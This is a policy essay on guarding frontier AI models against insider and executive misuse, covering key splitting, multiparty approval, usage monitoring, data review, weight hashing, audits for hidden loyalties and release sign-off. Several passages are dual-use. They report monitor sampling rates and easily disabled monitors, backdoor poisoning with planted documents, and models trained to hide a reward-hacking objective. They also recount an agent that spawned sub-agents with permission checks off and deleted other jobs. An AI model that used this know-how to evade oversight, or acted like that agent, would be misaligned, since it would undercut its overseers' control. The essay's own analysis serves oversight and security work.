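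Companies usually enforce such a rule with software. A server holds the key that decrypts the weights and releases it once enough people approve. This is convenient, but the key exists in one place the whole time, and the rule is only a setting. An administrator might be able to lower the number of required approvals from two to one, add a new approver or read the key from the server.

Threshold secret sharing removes this weakness by dividing the key itself. In the best-known method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, each person holds a number called a share. Any k shares are enough to calculate the key, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. An administrator therefore can't lower k by changing a setting.

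### A worked example

The 2-of-3 version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one doesn't. The example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so 17 becomes 0 and 22 becomes 5.

Let the secret key be 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks another number at random, here 5, and forms the line

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17).

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. Each of the three people receives the value at a different point:

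- Person 1 receives f(1) = 12.
- Person 2 receives f(2) = 17, which becomes 0.
- Person 3 receives f(3) = 22, which becomes 5.

Persons 1 and 2 can now recover the key. The line goes from 12 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 2, so its slope is −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the key, 12 − 5 = 7.

Persons 2 and 3 get the same answer. The slope between their shares is 5 − 0 = 5, and going back two steps from x = 2 to x = 0 gives 0 − 10 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17. For persons 1 and 3, the shares differ by 5 − 12 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, over two steps, so the slope is again 5 and the key is 7.

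From their own share, person 1 knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 12; if the key were 1, the slope would be 11, and so on through all 17 possible keys. Each key fits exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so the share doesn't help person 1 guess the key.

To require three people, the scheme uses a parabola instead of a line, since it takes three points to determine a parabola. Each additional person required raises the highest power of x by one. A key with only 17 possible values would be easy to guess, but the keys that RAND's SL2 requires are 256 bits long and have about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A company would split the key this way and leave the encrypted weights, which are far larger, in ordinary storage.

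### What a divided key leaves exposed

Whoever creates the shares has the whole key, at least briefly, and so does the machine on which people later combine them. A company can reduce the first problem by generating the key on an isolated device in front of witnesses and then erasing it. Some schemes avoid the second by letting each holder do part of the decryption separately, so nobody ever assembles the key.

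There is a larger gap after the weights are decrypted. To run a model, a company ordinarily decrypts its weights and loads them into the memory of many machines. If the model serves customers, the weights stay there all day. An administrator of those machines may be able to copy the weights without using the key.

RAND's main answer is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. The chip generates the encryption key and runs only code that the company has reviewed and signed, and that code can output the model's replies but never the weights. In 2024, RAND considered this a major improvement that was not yet ready for full commercial use, and noted that the versions then available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Even if the hardware works, an executive who can order a signature alone could have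 code signed that does output the weights.

The same applies to the approval software. Its administrators can often reset a password, register a replacement hardware key or create an account, and they report to managers who report to the chief executive. A dishonest executive might therefore bypass the approvers by telling an administrator to give him control of their accounts. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to avoid multiparty approval of sensitive code by using a "force" option or opening the files another way. Changing the number of approvals or the list of approvers should also require at least as many approvals as accessing the weights.

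Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) mentions that the company's Mythos Preview model is widely used internally but has no permission to manage access controls. This separation is sensible, and would be just as sensible for executives, since a chief executive rarely needs to administer an approval system personally. But software settings can't stop a chief executive from hiring, promoting or dismissing the people who administer it.

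### Why a third approver may add little

If approvers make mistakes independently, adding more of them greatly reduces the chance that an improper request gets through. If each wrongly approves one improper request in ten, two approvers would both approve one in a hundred, and three would all approve one in a thousand.

People who work for the same executive aren't independent. He can frighten them all, or persuade them all with the same false story. Let q be the probability that his authority sways every approver at once, and let p be the probability that each one otherwise errs. If the rule requires k approvals, an improper request passes with probability

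q + (1 − q)pᵏ.

The first term covers the cases in which authority sways everyone. In the remaining cases, all k people have to make the mistake separately. The table uses p = 0.1 and two values of q, all illustrative, since nobody has measured p or q at an AI company.

| Approvals required | q = 0.2 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.2008 | 0.021 |

With q at 0.2, a second approver reduces the risk noticeably, but a third reduces it only from 0.208 to 0.2008, and adding more can't bring it below 0.2. Cutting q to 0.02 lowers the risk with two approvers to about 0.03. With a single approver whom the executive can hardly influence, the risk is 0.118, which is lower than the 0.2008 for three approvers who are all exposed to his pressure.

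The formula is too simple because it treats pressure as all or nothing. An executive may win over four people and fail with the fifth, so extra approvers also provide some protection against pressure. They are most useful when they differ from one another. Three engineers on the same team probably share a manager and a set of assumptions, so they are more likely to give way for the same reason than an engineer, a lawyer and somebody appointed by the board.

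The formula also holds only if the executive asks exactly k people. Under a 2-of-3 rule, he can ask all three and needs only two to agree. Even with no shared pressure, the chance that at least two of the three err is 0.028, nearly three times the 0.01 for a fixed pair. With five possible approvers and two approvals required, it rises to about 0.08. A larger pool makes it easier to find someone who is available, but also someone who will agree. The company can keep the executive from simply asking someone else after a refusal by freezing the request until a person outside his chain of command has reviewed it.

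To lower q, the company can take away the executive's power over an approver's job, as it would for any controller. It can also have approvers decide without seeing one another's answers, so that one approval doesn't influence the next. A stronger measure would be to give one key share to an outsider, such as a law firm or a trustee, and require that share for any full copy of the weights. The outsider might not understand the technical reason for a request well, which would raise p. But with q at 0.02, two approvers who each err one time in four would let through only about 8% of improper requests, compared with 20% for three careful subordinates.

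### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is the stronger of the two sets of safeguards that Anthropic applies to its current models. It covers misuse by customers and theft of the weights. The original security standard was meant to protect the weights from all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and described this as a minor revision.

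In Anthropic's February 2026 report, a "sophisticated insider" is anyone, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. This includes the engineer with the crashing model, even on her first day, and any executive who may file the same request. Anthropic requires a second person to approve what these insiders do, but it does not claim that its controls would stop them if they tried to steal the weights.

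Anthropic's stated reason in 2026 was the shortfall in security investment that Delaney and colleagues quoted. This reason has some merit, since admitting a gap is more useful to outsiders than claiming to have closed it, and RAND's experts thought that insider threats needed significant effort. But the timing invites suspicion. According to The Next Web, Anthropic first deployed models with its new bioweapons filters in the same month, so the company narrowed its security standard at about the time it first had to meet it.

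Critics argued that the exclusion removed the people with the best opportunity to steal the weights. One online dispute concerned the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models on their own hardware. On one reading of the policy, the heads of those companies count as sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic can't use their machines without giving them authorised access to the weights. A critic concluded that Anthropic would not regard it as a security incident if such an executive downloaded the weights to a personal computer.

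That conclusion goes too far. Permission to host the weights need not include permission to work on them without extensive logging, and anyone who exceeded their permission would be committing a breach. The critic later accepted part of this answer, but still thought that the definition excluded hundreds of people with both opportunity and motive, many of them outside Anthropic and with different interests, and that readers of the policy would not realise this.

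The remaining objection is sound, because calling a download a breach gives Anthropic grounds to complain afterwards, while the security standard concerns whether its defences are designed to prevent the download. The head of a cloud company also doesn't need a personal login, since he, like the developer's own chief executive, has authority over people who have one. Splitting authority inside Anthropic would not bind him, but a key that only the protected chip can use would make his staff's cooperation less useful to him.

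The exclusion also makes ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. RAND defines SL3 as security that can probably stop insiders, while ASL-3 does not cover insiders who can reach the weights.

Anthropic repeated the definition, the exclusion and the list of controls in its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. It also wrote that it had found errors in its security and other processes, and that this level of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. Its next general risk report came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review, found that offensive hacking ability had driven more of the report's changes than anything else, and listed the appendix on weight security among the places where this appears. If models are becoming better at breaking into computers, a company has reason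 to strengthen its defences against outsiders first, but doing so puts no new limits on executives.

### Emergency access

Rules that require several people to approve access can block it in an emergency. If an earthquake cuts off two of three key holders, the company may be unable to restore a service that hospitals use. Many organisations therefore keep a "break-glass" account, an emergency login that bypasses the usual approvals. An executive who can declare an emergency could use that account to take the weights.

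At SL5, RAND rules out any alternative way to recover a lost key and prefers a service outage to connecting an outside device to the isolated network. A company that followed this rule and lost its keys would lose the model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so the loss would be expensive even at 2024 prices. Secret sharing reduces this risk without adding a back door. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three shares can recover the key, so the company can lose two.

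Most emergencies don't require anyone to read the weights. To fix a crashed service, an engineer may need to restart machines, redirect traffic or return to an earlier approved version. The company can set up these actions in advance and let one person on duty trigger them. The emergency account then doesn't need permission to copy the weights, and an executive who demands that permission during an outage has to explain why.

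For the few emergencies that remain, a company could require two people on call instead of the normal three, let the access expire after an hour, and send an immediate alert to a director. The alert should be automatic, because an executive could tell staff not to bother the board. Someone independent should review each use within days to check whether the emergency was real. An executive planning to misuse the emergency account might first raise a false alarm, which is an easy way to find out whether the account works and who notices.

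Deliberate delay can also be a problem in an emergency. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before approving a proposed change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that others have time to see the change and object. This prevents an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. The delay would also help against an executive, because people who would give way in a meeting may reconsider by the next morning. To allow for emergencies, a company can waive the delay for a change that fixes a vulnerability but keep it for any change that widens access.

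### The cost to research

These controls take time from people whose work is to improve models quickly. RAND found particular disagreement about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or not worthwhile. They disagreed as sharply about limits on output. Some considered these a very useful protection that would barely affect ordinary work, and others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate research.

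Restricting access to weights is difficult partly because many research tools assume full access. RAND notes that none of its suggested interfaces work with popular software for debugging or for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Safety researchers need such tools, so a badly designed control could slow the work that finds dangerous behaviour. An executive could also use this problem as a pretext for relaxing the rules. A request made for the sake of safety research is hard to refuse, and it may be sincere.

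Approvers also become less careful when they receive too many requests. Anthropic describes a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming tool, which asks employees to review certain commands before it runs them. Almost all the commands are harmless, and Anthropic believes this has made its staff less careful. It found the review weak even against simple attempts to disguise a command, and most users let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without asking. Approving a colleague's request is more serious than approving a command, but somebody who sees 40 ordinary requests a day will probably spend little time on the next one. Routine therefore raises p for every approver in the formula above.

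The better remedy is to reduce the number of requests. RAND suggests reviewed interfaces that let researchers do common tasks, such as fine-tuning a model, without being able to extract the weights. If these work well, most researchers never have to ask for direct access, and the approvers see only unusual cases. The main burden on the company is the engineering time needed at the start. An executive's request would also stand out more, because few people would still have an ordinary reason to open the files.

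## Monitoring how insiders use and change models

Multi-party authorization protects the files that hold a model's weights, but it doesn't restrict what an executive asks the model through an internal interface. If an executive has someone alter the model to favour his interests, authorization is required only if that person needs direct access to the files. The company therefore also has to monitor how insiders use and change its models.

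### Anthropic's recommendation on chief executives

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, pairs AI capability thresholds with safeguards. One threshold is AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that stage make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument should account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and for unauthorised changes to models. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring that stop staff and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", from bypassing it.

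Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry. It lists its own plans in a separate column and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally, because a careful developer that paused alone might leave the lead to careless ones. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI analyse them for security threats, training data that conflicts with the company's published rules for its models, and concerning behaviour by human or AI insiders. The plan arguably covers the chief executive as an insider, but it doesn't mention him or name anyone who would act on a finding about him.

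The industry recommendations would guide Anthropic's own conduct in one situation. If Anthropic had such a capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument along the same lines. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that under the February 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic itself judges whether the argument it promised is good.

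Competition is also a weaker reason not to commit to this safeguard than to most others. Pausing development could put Anthropic behind its competitors, but logging the chief executive's use of a model would hardly slow the company's work. Anthropic could adopt this part of the recommendation even if its competitors did not.

When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, it argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. It was considering biological and similar weapons, where the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. The argument doesn't apply when someone misuses a model to gain power, because one well-placed person may be enough to do the harm.

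### Progress on the development records

Anthropic calls its planned monitoring an "eyes on everything" state and has set a target date of 1 January 2027. It logs updates to its safety goals in its public roadmap. By 19 October 2026 the log had entries on several other goals but none on this one, and the target date had not changed since at least May. Work may well have continued without being logged. The goal is also vaguely worded. Anthropic promises to be "moving toward" the state, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether it has succeeded.

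Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. At the end of November, it postponed training its next frontier model from November to January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens already moved. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

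The timetable is tight because the records are due around early 2027, and Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as then. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in February 2026 the company listed a pilot in which staff would use models only through programming interfaces and never handle raw weights. The pilot may have been useful for monitoring, since it would give a monitor one place to watch. But Anthropic chose two other projects, though one of them relates to tampering.

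Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account of all this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the roadmap as a gain in transparency but noted that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

### Rules for internal use

Logs are hard to interpret without a policy that defines misuse. A chief executive might spend an evening asking a model without guardrails how a rival's computer network might be vulnerable. If no rule forbids this, a reviewer who notices can only say it looks odd, and the executive can answer that he was testing the product.

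A useful internal policy would list the purposes for which staff may run a model without guardrails, such as measuring dangerous capabilities. It would ban some uses outright, including training a model to be secretly loyal to someone, and the same rules would apply to executives as to everyone else. Staff would have to state a purpose for each session, as they do when requesting the weights.

Developers have tended to regulate their own staff more lightly than their customers. Anthropic's 2024 policy required intensive adversarial testing before general release but accepted access controls and monitoring for internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, collects complaints from critics including Nathan Calvin, who claimed that the company's separate legal compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Chief executive Dario Amodei replied to Calvin by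 listing costly safety decisions the company had made, including supporting SB 53 and delaying Mythos.

The log should record who used which version of the model, what they asked, what it answered and which safeguards were off. If it records only the time and the account, reviewers can't tell misuse from routine use by a chief executive who uses the model every evening. Full transcripts reveal much more, so executives who discuss lawsuits, acquisitions and colleagues' pay with the model may resist them.

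### What Anthropic monitored in 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes internal monitoring in unusual detail. The blogger rud.is extracted the share of each kind of internal traffic that the company's automated monitors check afterward.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
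| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Request and output | 25% |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

"Tool use" means that the model acts through other software, for example by running commands. An executive who only asks for advice would probably fall in the last row. If a monitor samples each exchange independently at a rate r, the chance that it sees at least one of m exchanges is

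1 − (1 − r)ᵐ.

The chance of monitoring at least one of 100 exchanges is about 2% at the 0.02% rate and 18% at the 0.2% rate. At 25%, it is almost certain. Even then, a person might not see the exchange, because the system filters what it flags and passes about 50 records of model activity a week to researchers for manual review.

Anthropic built these monitors mainly to catch misbehaving models, and describes them in its report's chapter on misalignment, so the rates don't reflect a decision to leave executives alone. But a company that wanted to watch its insiders would need to monitor ordinary conversations at much higher rates, at least when someone uses a model without guardrails.

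According to rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges that the monitors can be disabled in simple ways, which it describes only in the unredacted report. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff learned of the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and mistakenly deleted others, but it has no transcript to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked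 the agents, although monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

In its August post, Anthropic wrote that it was building further controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards. That is a reasonable way to prevent accidents, but an executive who wants weaker safeguards will ask for them, so the same controls would have to block the request or at least record it.

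### Contractors and the missing filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters failed on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors, vetted only by the firms that hired them. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have flagged. About 133 million exchanges passed through the platforms, and Anthropic later ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety testing, that search flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

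The Next Web reported that Anthropic had not considered these platforms a risk when it wrote its February 2026 report. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. An internal monitoring plan can fail in the same way if it leaves out the executive's own tools.

On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of these models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, again without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and ended the access within 90 minutes. The contractors never accessed the model's weights, so controls on copying weights would not have helped.

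These cases involve contractors, an agent and badly chosen settings, and none is evidence of misuse by an executive. But an executive could deliberately exploit the same gaps, for example by asking for an account that the monitors don't cover.

Keeping records does not ensure that anyone reads them. During security tests in 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations outside the test environment. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote in a September letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a company that missed this might miss other things in its logs.

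### Separate review of code and training data

An executive who wants a model to favour him could have an engineer change the training code or add examples to the data. A company can make this harder by having another team review both before training starts. The reviewers should work for a different manager and inspect the exact code and data to be used, because a written description can omit the changes. The training system should reject any code or data that the reviewers haven't approved.

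Reviewers can't read all the data, so they have to sample it, and the formula for monitoring applies here too. Suppose somebody plants 250 documents, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the experiment described earlier. A random 1% sample has about a 92% chance of containing at least one of them, but a 0.1% sample has only a 22% chance. The reviewer must then recognise the planted document, and one that subtly praises an executive's judgement may look much like any other opinion.

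Anthropic used to check a representative sample of its later-stage training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how its Claude models should behave. By October 2026 it had stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat on a sample also found nothing. Dropping a check that only duplicates others is sensible if the aim is to catch mistakes. The case for dropping it is weaker if the aim is to prevent deliberate tampering, since a regular check may find nothing because it has deterred people from trying.

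Anthropic designed that process to catch conflicts that Claude could detect. AI reviewers can read far more data than people can, but if someone has already altered the reviewing model, it may approve data that would give its successor the same loyalty. A company can reduce this risk by using a model from before the suspected change or one from another developer.

### Fingerprints of weights

A company can check whether someone has changed a model after approval by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the file, with the hash recorded at approval. A common method, SHA-256, produces 256 bits whether the file is a letter or a two-terabyte model. Even a slight change to a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so the company can give it to outsiders.

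When the company approved a model, a separate team would calculate the hash of the model file and send it to several holders, such as the board's lawyer, an outside auditor and a government office. If an executive altered the file afterwards, it would no longer match that hash. He could replace a record kept by his own staff, but he would also have to persuade every outside holder to change theirs.

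A matching hash proves that the file is identical to the one the team fingerprinted, but not that the fingerprinted file was free of tampering. If an engineer had inserted a secret loyalty before the fingerprint was taken, the hash would still match. It also doesn't show whether someone has copied the weights or what anyone has asked the model to do.

Fingerprints taken throughout training are more useful. If the company records a hash of each saved version, along with the code and data used to produce the next one, investigators can look for an unreported step at the end of training, where Davidson thought a secret loyalty would be easiest to add. If they test an archived copy years later, they can also use its hash to check whether anyone has swapped it.

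Legitimate changes complicate this. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes every hash. Someone independent has to repeat the conversion from the approved weights and check that the result matches the compressed model. Otherwise, someone could pass off any alteration as compression.

An executive could also leave the approved weights untouched in storage and answer requests with an altered copy. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, and the company now attaches digital signatures to all its internal model traffic. By October 2026, the signatures had revealed one rare and harmless error. These measures come close to solving the problem, provided that the executive can't obtain the signing keys or have his own machines exempted from signing.

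### Changes to Grok's instructions

A model's behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Editing the prompt takes minutes, requires no training and doesn't change the weights or their hash.

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction for it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that the company had reversed it, and that Musk had not been involved.

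In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to the company, this person, whom it didn't name, had circumvented its existing review of such changes. xAI promised to add checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish the instructions.

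Both accounts show that one person could change what a widely used model told the public about politics, and that this happened twice in three months. They rest on xAI's own investigation, which outsiders couldn't check, and neither is evidence that an executive ordered the change. Publishing the instructions helps because outsiders can compare them with the model's behaviour, although they have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Hashing the instructions together with the weights, and sending both to outside holders, would make it easier to prove that the published instructions secretly differed from those in use.

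### Audits for secret loyalties

A secret loyalty differs from the Grok changes because the model conceals it. The model might behave normally for everyone until a particular name or phrase appears. Auditors can look for a secret loyalty mainly by questioning the model in many settings, searching its training data, or studying its internal workings.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in its training, and to deny having this aim. One of these supposed errors was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with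 the model, did not.

AI auditors have so far done less well at the same puzzle. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a single AI investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, rising to 42% when another system pooled the findings of many investigators. A company can run AI audits on every version of a model, which would be too expensive with four teams of researchers.

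*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is a broader test that uses 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. The behaviours are of 14 kinds, including secret loyalty to a country. Success in finding them depended heavily on the training method. Investigators found a behaviour more easily if the model had learned it from invented documents than from examples of the conduct, and more careful training in concealment made detection harder. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help much when an AI investigator used them.

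These results probably overstate an auditor's chances against a capable executive. The investigators in such tests know or can guess that there is something to find. The researchers also planted fairly broad behaviours that show up in many conversations. A loyalty triggered by one secret password could go undetected through almost any amount of questioning. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect by testing a model's responses. A sophisticated loyalty that guides a model's judgement over months would be broader than such a backdoor, and may need broad training that leaves more traces.

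The same evidence shows fairly clearly that auditors do much worse when they can only converse with the model than when they have its weights and training data. An executive could therefore weaken an audit simply by citing trade secrets to deny that access. Auditors also need a record of all the data, since they can't search for documents the company has left out.

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. According to thezvi, its definition covers any misalignment that a person or AI creates on purpose, including through poisoned data, so it would cover a secret loyalty. However, such misalignment could go undetected for a time if a model is used before its alignment audit is complete. Under a goal that Anthropic has since retired, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its safety policy, could, and usually would,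 allow temporary internal use of a new model before the audit was complete.

### Refusal by the model

The model itself could also refuse an executive's request. Forethought worries that AI may replace the people whose refusal now limits leaders, and a model trained to refuse would restore part of that limit. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials who have traditionally had to cooperate for a power grab to succeed. It asks Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether the process is fair, whether the resulting power is subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are hiding what they do.

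If Claude has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive. It should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Anthropic chose this limited form of refusal because a model that actively fights its developer would be dangerous whenever it misjudged the situation.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is less direct. In a 2025 edition, OpenAI wrote that humanity should control how AI is used, and that it would not allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. This is more a promise about the company's conduct than an order to the model. But some of the rules have "root" status, which means that even OpenAI's own system messages can't override them.

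Testing whether models keep to such rules is harder than writing them. Anthropic's automated alignment assessment measures agreement with the constitution, and the company reports the result for every model it assesses. A general score is weak evidence of how a model would respond in the rare case that an executive tries to misuse it. A better test would have a convincing senior officer ask for help hiding a training run from the board, and then repeat the request in pieces that each look harmless. An executive is well placed to give a false but plausible reason, and the model may have no way to check it.

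A more serious objection is that whoever controls training can change the rules. An executive might order a new version of Anthropic's constitution without the relevant passage, or use a model that never learned to refuse. The constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline models and doesn't fully cover some specialised ones. Anthropic also gives itself up to 90 days after deploying a model trained on a revised constitution to publish the revision, which could be long enough for an insider to use the model internally.

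Refusal still has some value, because retraining takes time and computing power, and a log may record it. If AI systems do most of the research, the executive may need existing models to help build one that is loyal to him, and they might refuse. Staff and auditors can also compare the training data with the published rules. An unexplained set of examples that teaches Claude to obey one officer would contradict those rules.

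### Who reads the logs about the chief executive

These records are of little use if only the chief executive's subordinates read them. AI analysis can remove some of the discomfort of reporting him, because an employee doesn't have to risk their career to flag his activity. But somebody still chooses what the software flags and who receives its alerts, and an administrator can exempt an account.

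The company could send alerts about senior officers directly to a board committee, or to an outside reviewer the committee appoints. A complete copy of the logs should go to storage that no executive or administrator can edit, and any request to exempt an account from monitoring should also trigger an alert. To protect confidential business, the reviewer could start with the passages the software flags and open the full transcript only if a second reviewer agrees.

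Directors can test the alert route before a real incident occurs. If the chief executive agrees in advance to tests at unannounced times, an outside firm could use his account to make a request that clearly breaks the internal policy. The route works if the alert reaches the committee the same day, but not if it goes to his assistant instead or to no one.

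## Release approvals: who signs, and who can overrule

Tests and logs can reveal problems with a model, but someone still has to decide whether to release it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive takes part in that decision, so requiring approval can restrain him only if another person must agree or can overrule him.

### From test results to signature at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a new model helps skilled people with part of a weapons project, but they can't tell how much. Under version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a Risk Report carries that finding to the people who sign. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months to describe the dangers of its models and explain whether the benefits justify them.

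At Anthropic, specialist staff assess the risk and draft a report. Other employees then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Once they approve the report, they must promptly send it, with their decision and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

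Sending the criticism with the report is a good safeguard because the chief executive can't leave out the objections without breaking the procedure. At least 200 employees also receive the full report, so many people who know the work could spot a false statement in it. But the directors and trustees learn of the decision after the two officers have made it. Under the versions in force in 2024 and 2025, the officers had to inform them before going ahead.

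Anthropic requires additional approval when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in a release decision. The argument is that the model adds little danger because competitors' models already create it. In that case, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report. The extra check makes sense, because every developer could justify a release by pointing to the others. However, Anthropic doesn't say who judges whether the role is major, and officers who want to proceed could put more weight on their other reasons. A director could ask whether the officers would still release the model if no competitor had anything similar. If they wouldn't, the argument is playing a major role.

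These steps apply to Risk Reports, and Anthropic doesn't produce one for every launch. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The RSO's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions, but Anthropic doesn't promise that staff will criticise the case for each launch or that the board will be told about the launch. Between reports, the main published safeguard on a launch is therefore one officer's approval.

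### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in October 2024, AI Productivity reported. He took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't name the RSO or specify who the RSO reports to. A co-founder can probably refuse a chief executive more easily than a newly hired compliance officer could. But one who also leads scientific work has reasons to want a launch, and presumably owns shares whose value may depend on it.

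Both officers must approve a Risk Report, so presumably either can block it. Anthropic's policy doesn't say how to settle a disagreement. The duty to inform the board begins only once both have approved a report, so a refusal could stay between them. The policy also doesn't say who appoints or removes an RSO.

A short addition to the approval rules would solve most of this problem. The company could require both officers to send the board their reasons within two days if either refused to approve a release, and require the chief executive to get the board's consent before replacing the RSO. This would add no steps when the two officers agreed.

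The officers can propose changes to the policy, but they can't lower the formal standard by themselves because the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer does, however, make "judgment calls" on what the policy means. The standard also became less definite in February 2026. Before then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI notes that the original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

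Under the older rule, an RSO who wanted to refuse approval could point to a missing safeguard. Now the RSO usually has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, and the chief executive probably knows more about the benefits. The new standard may more accurately reflect how companies decide, but it gives a lone objector less to rely on.

### OpenAI's advisers and the chief executive

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Before deploying a model, OpenAI tests it against performance levels fixed in advance. A high score suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold, and OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. The conclusion is a "holistic judgment" that no single score determines. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety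 leaders, advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

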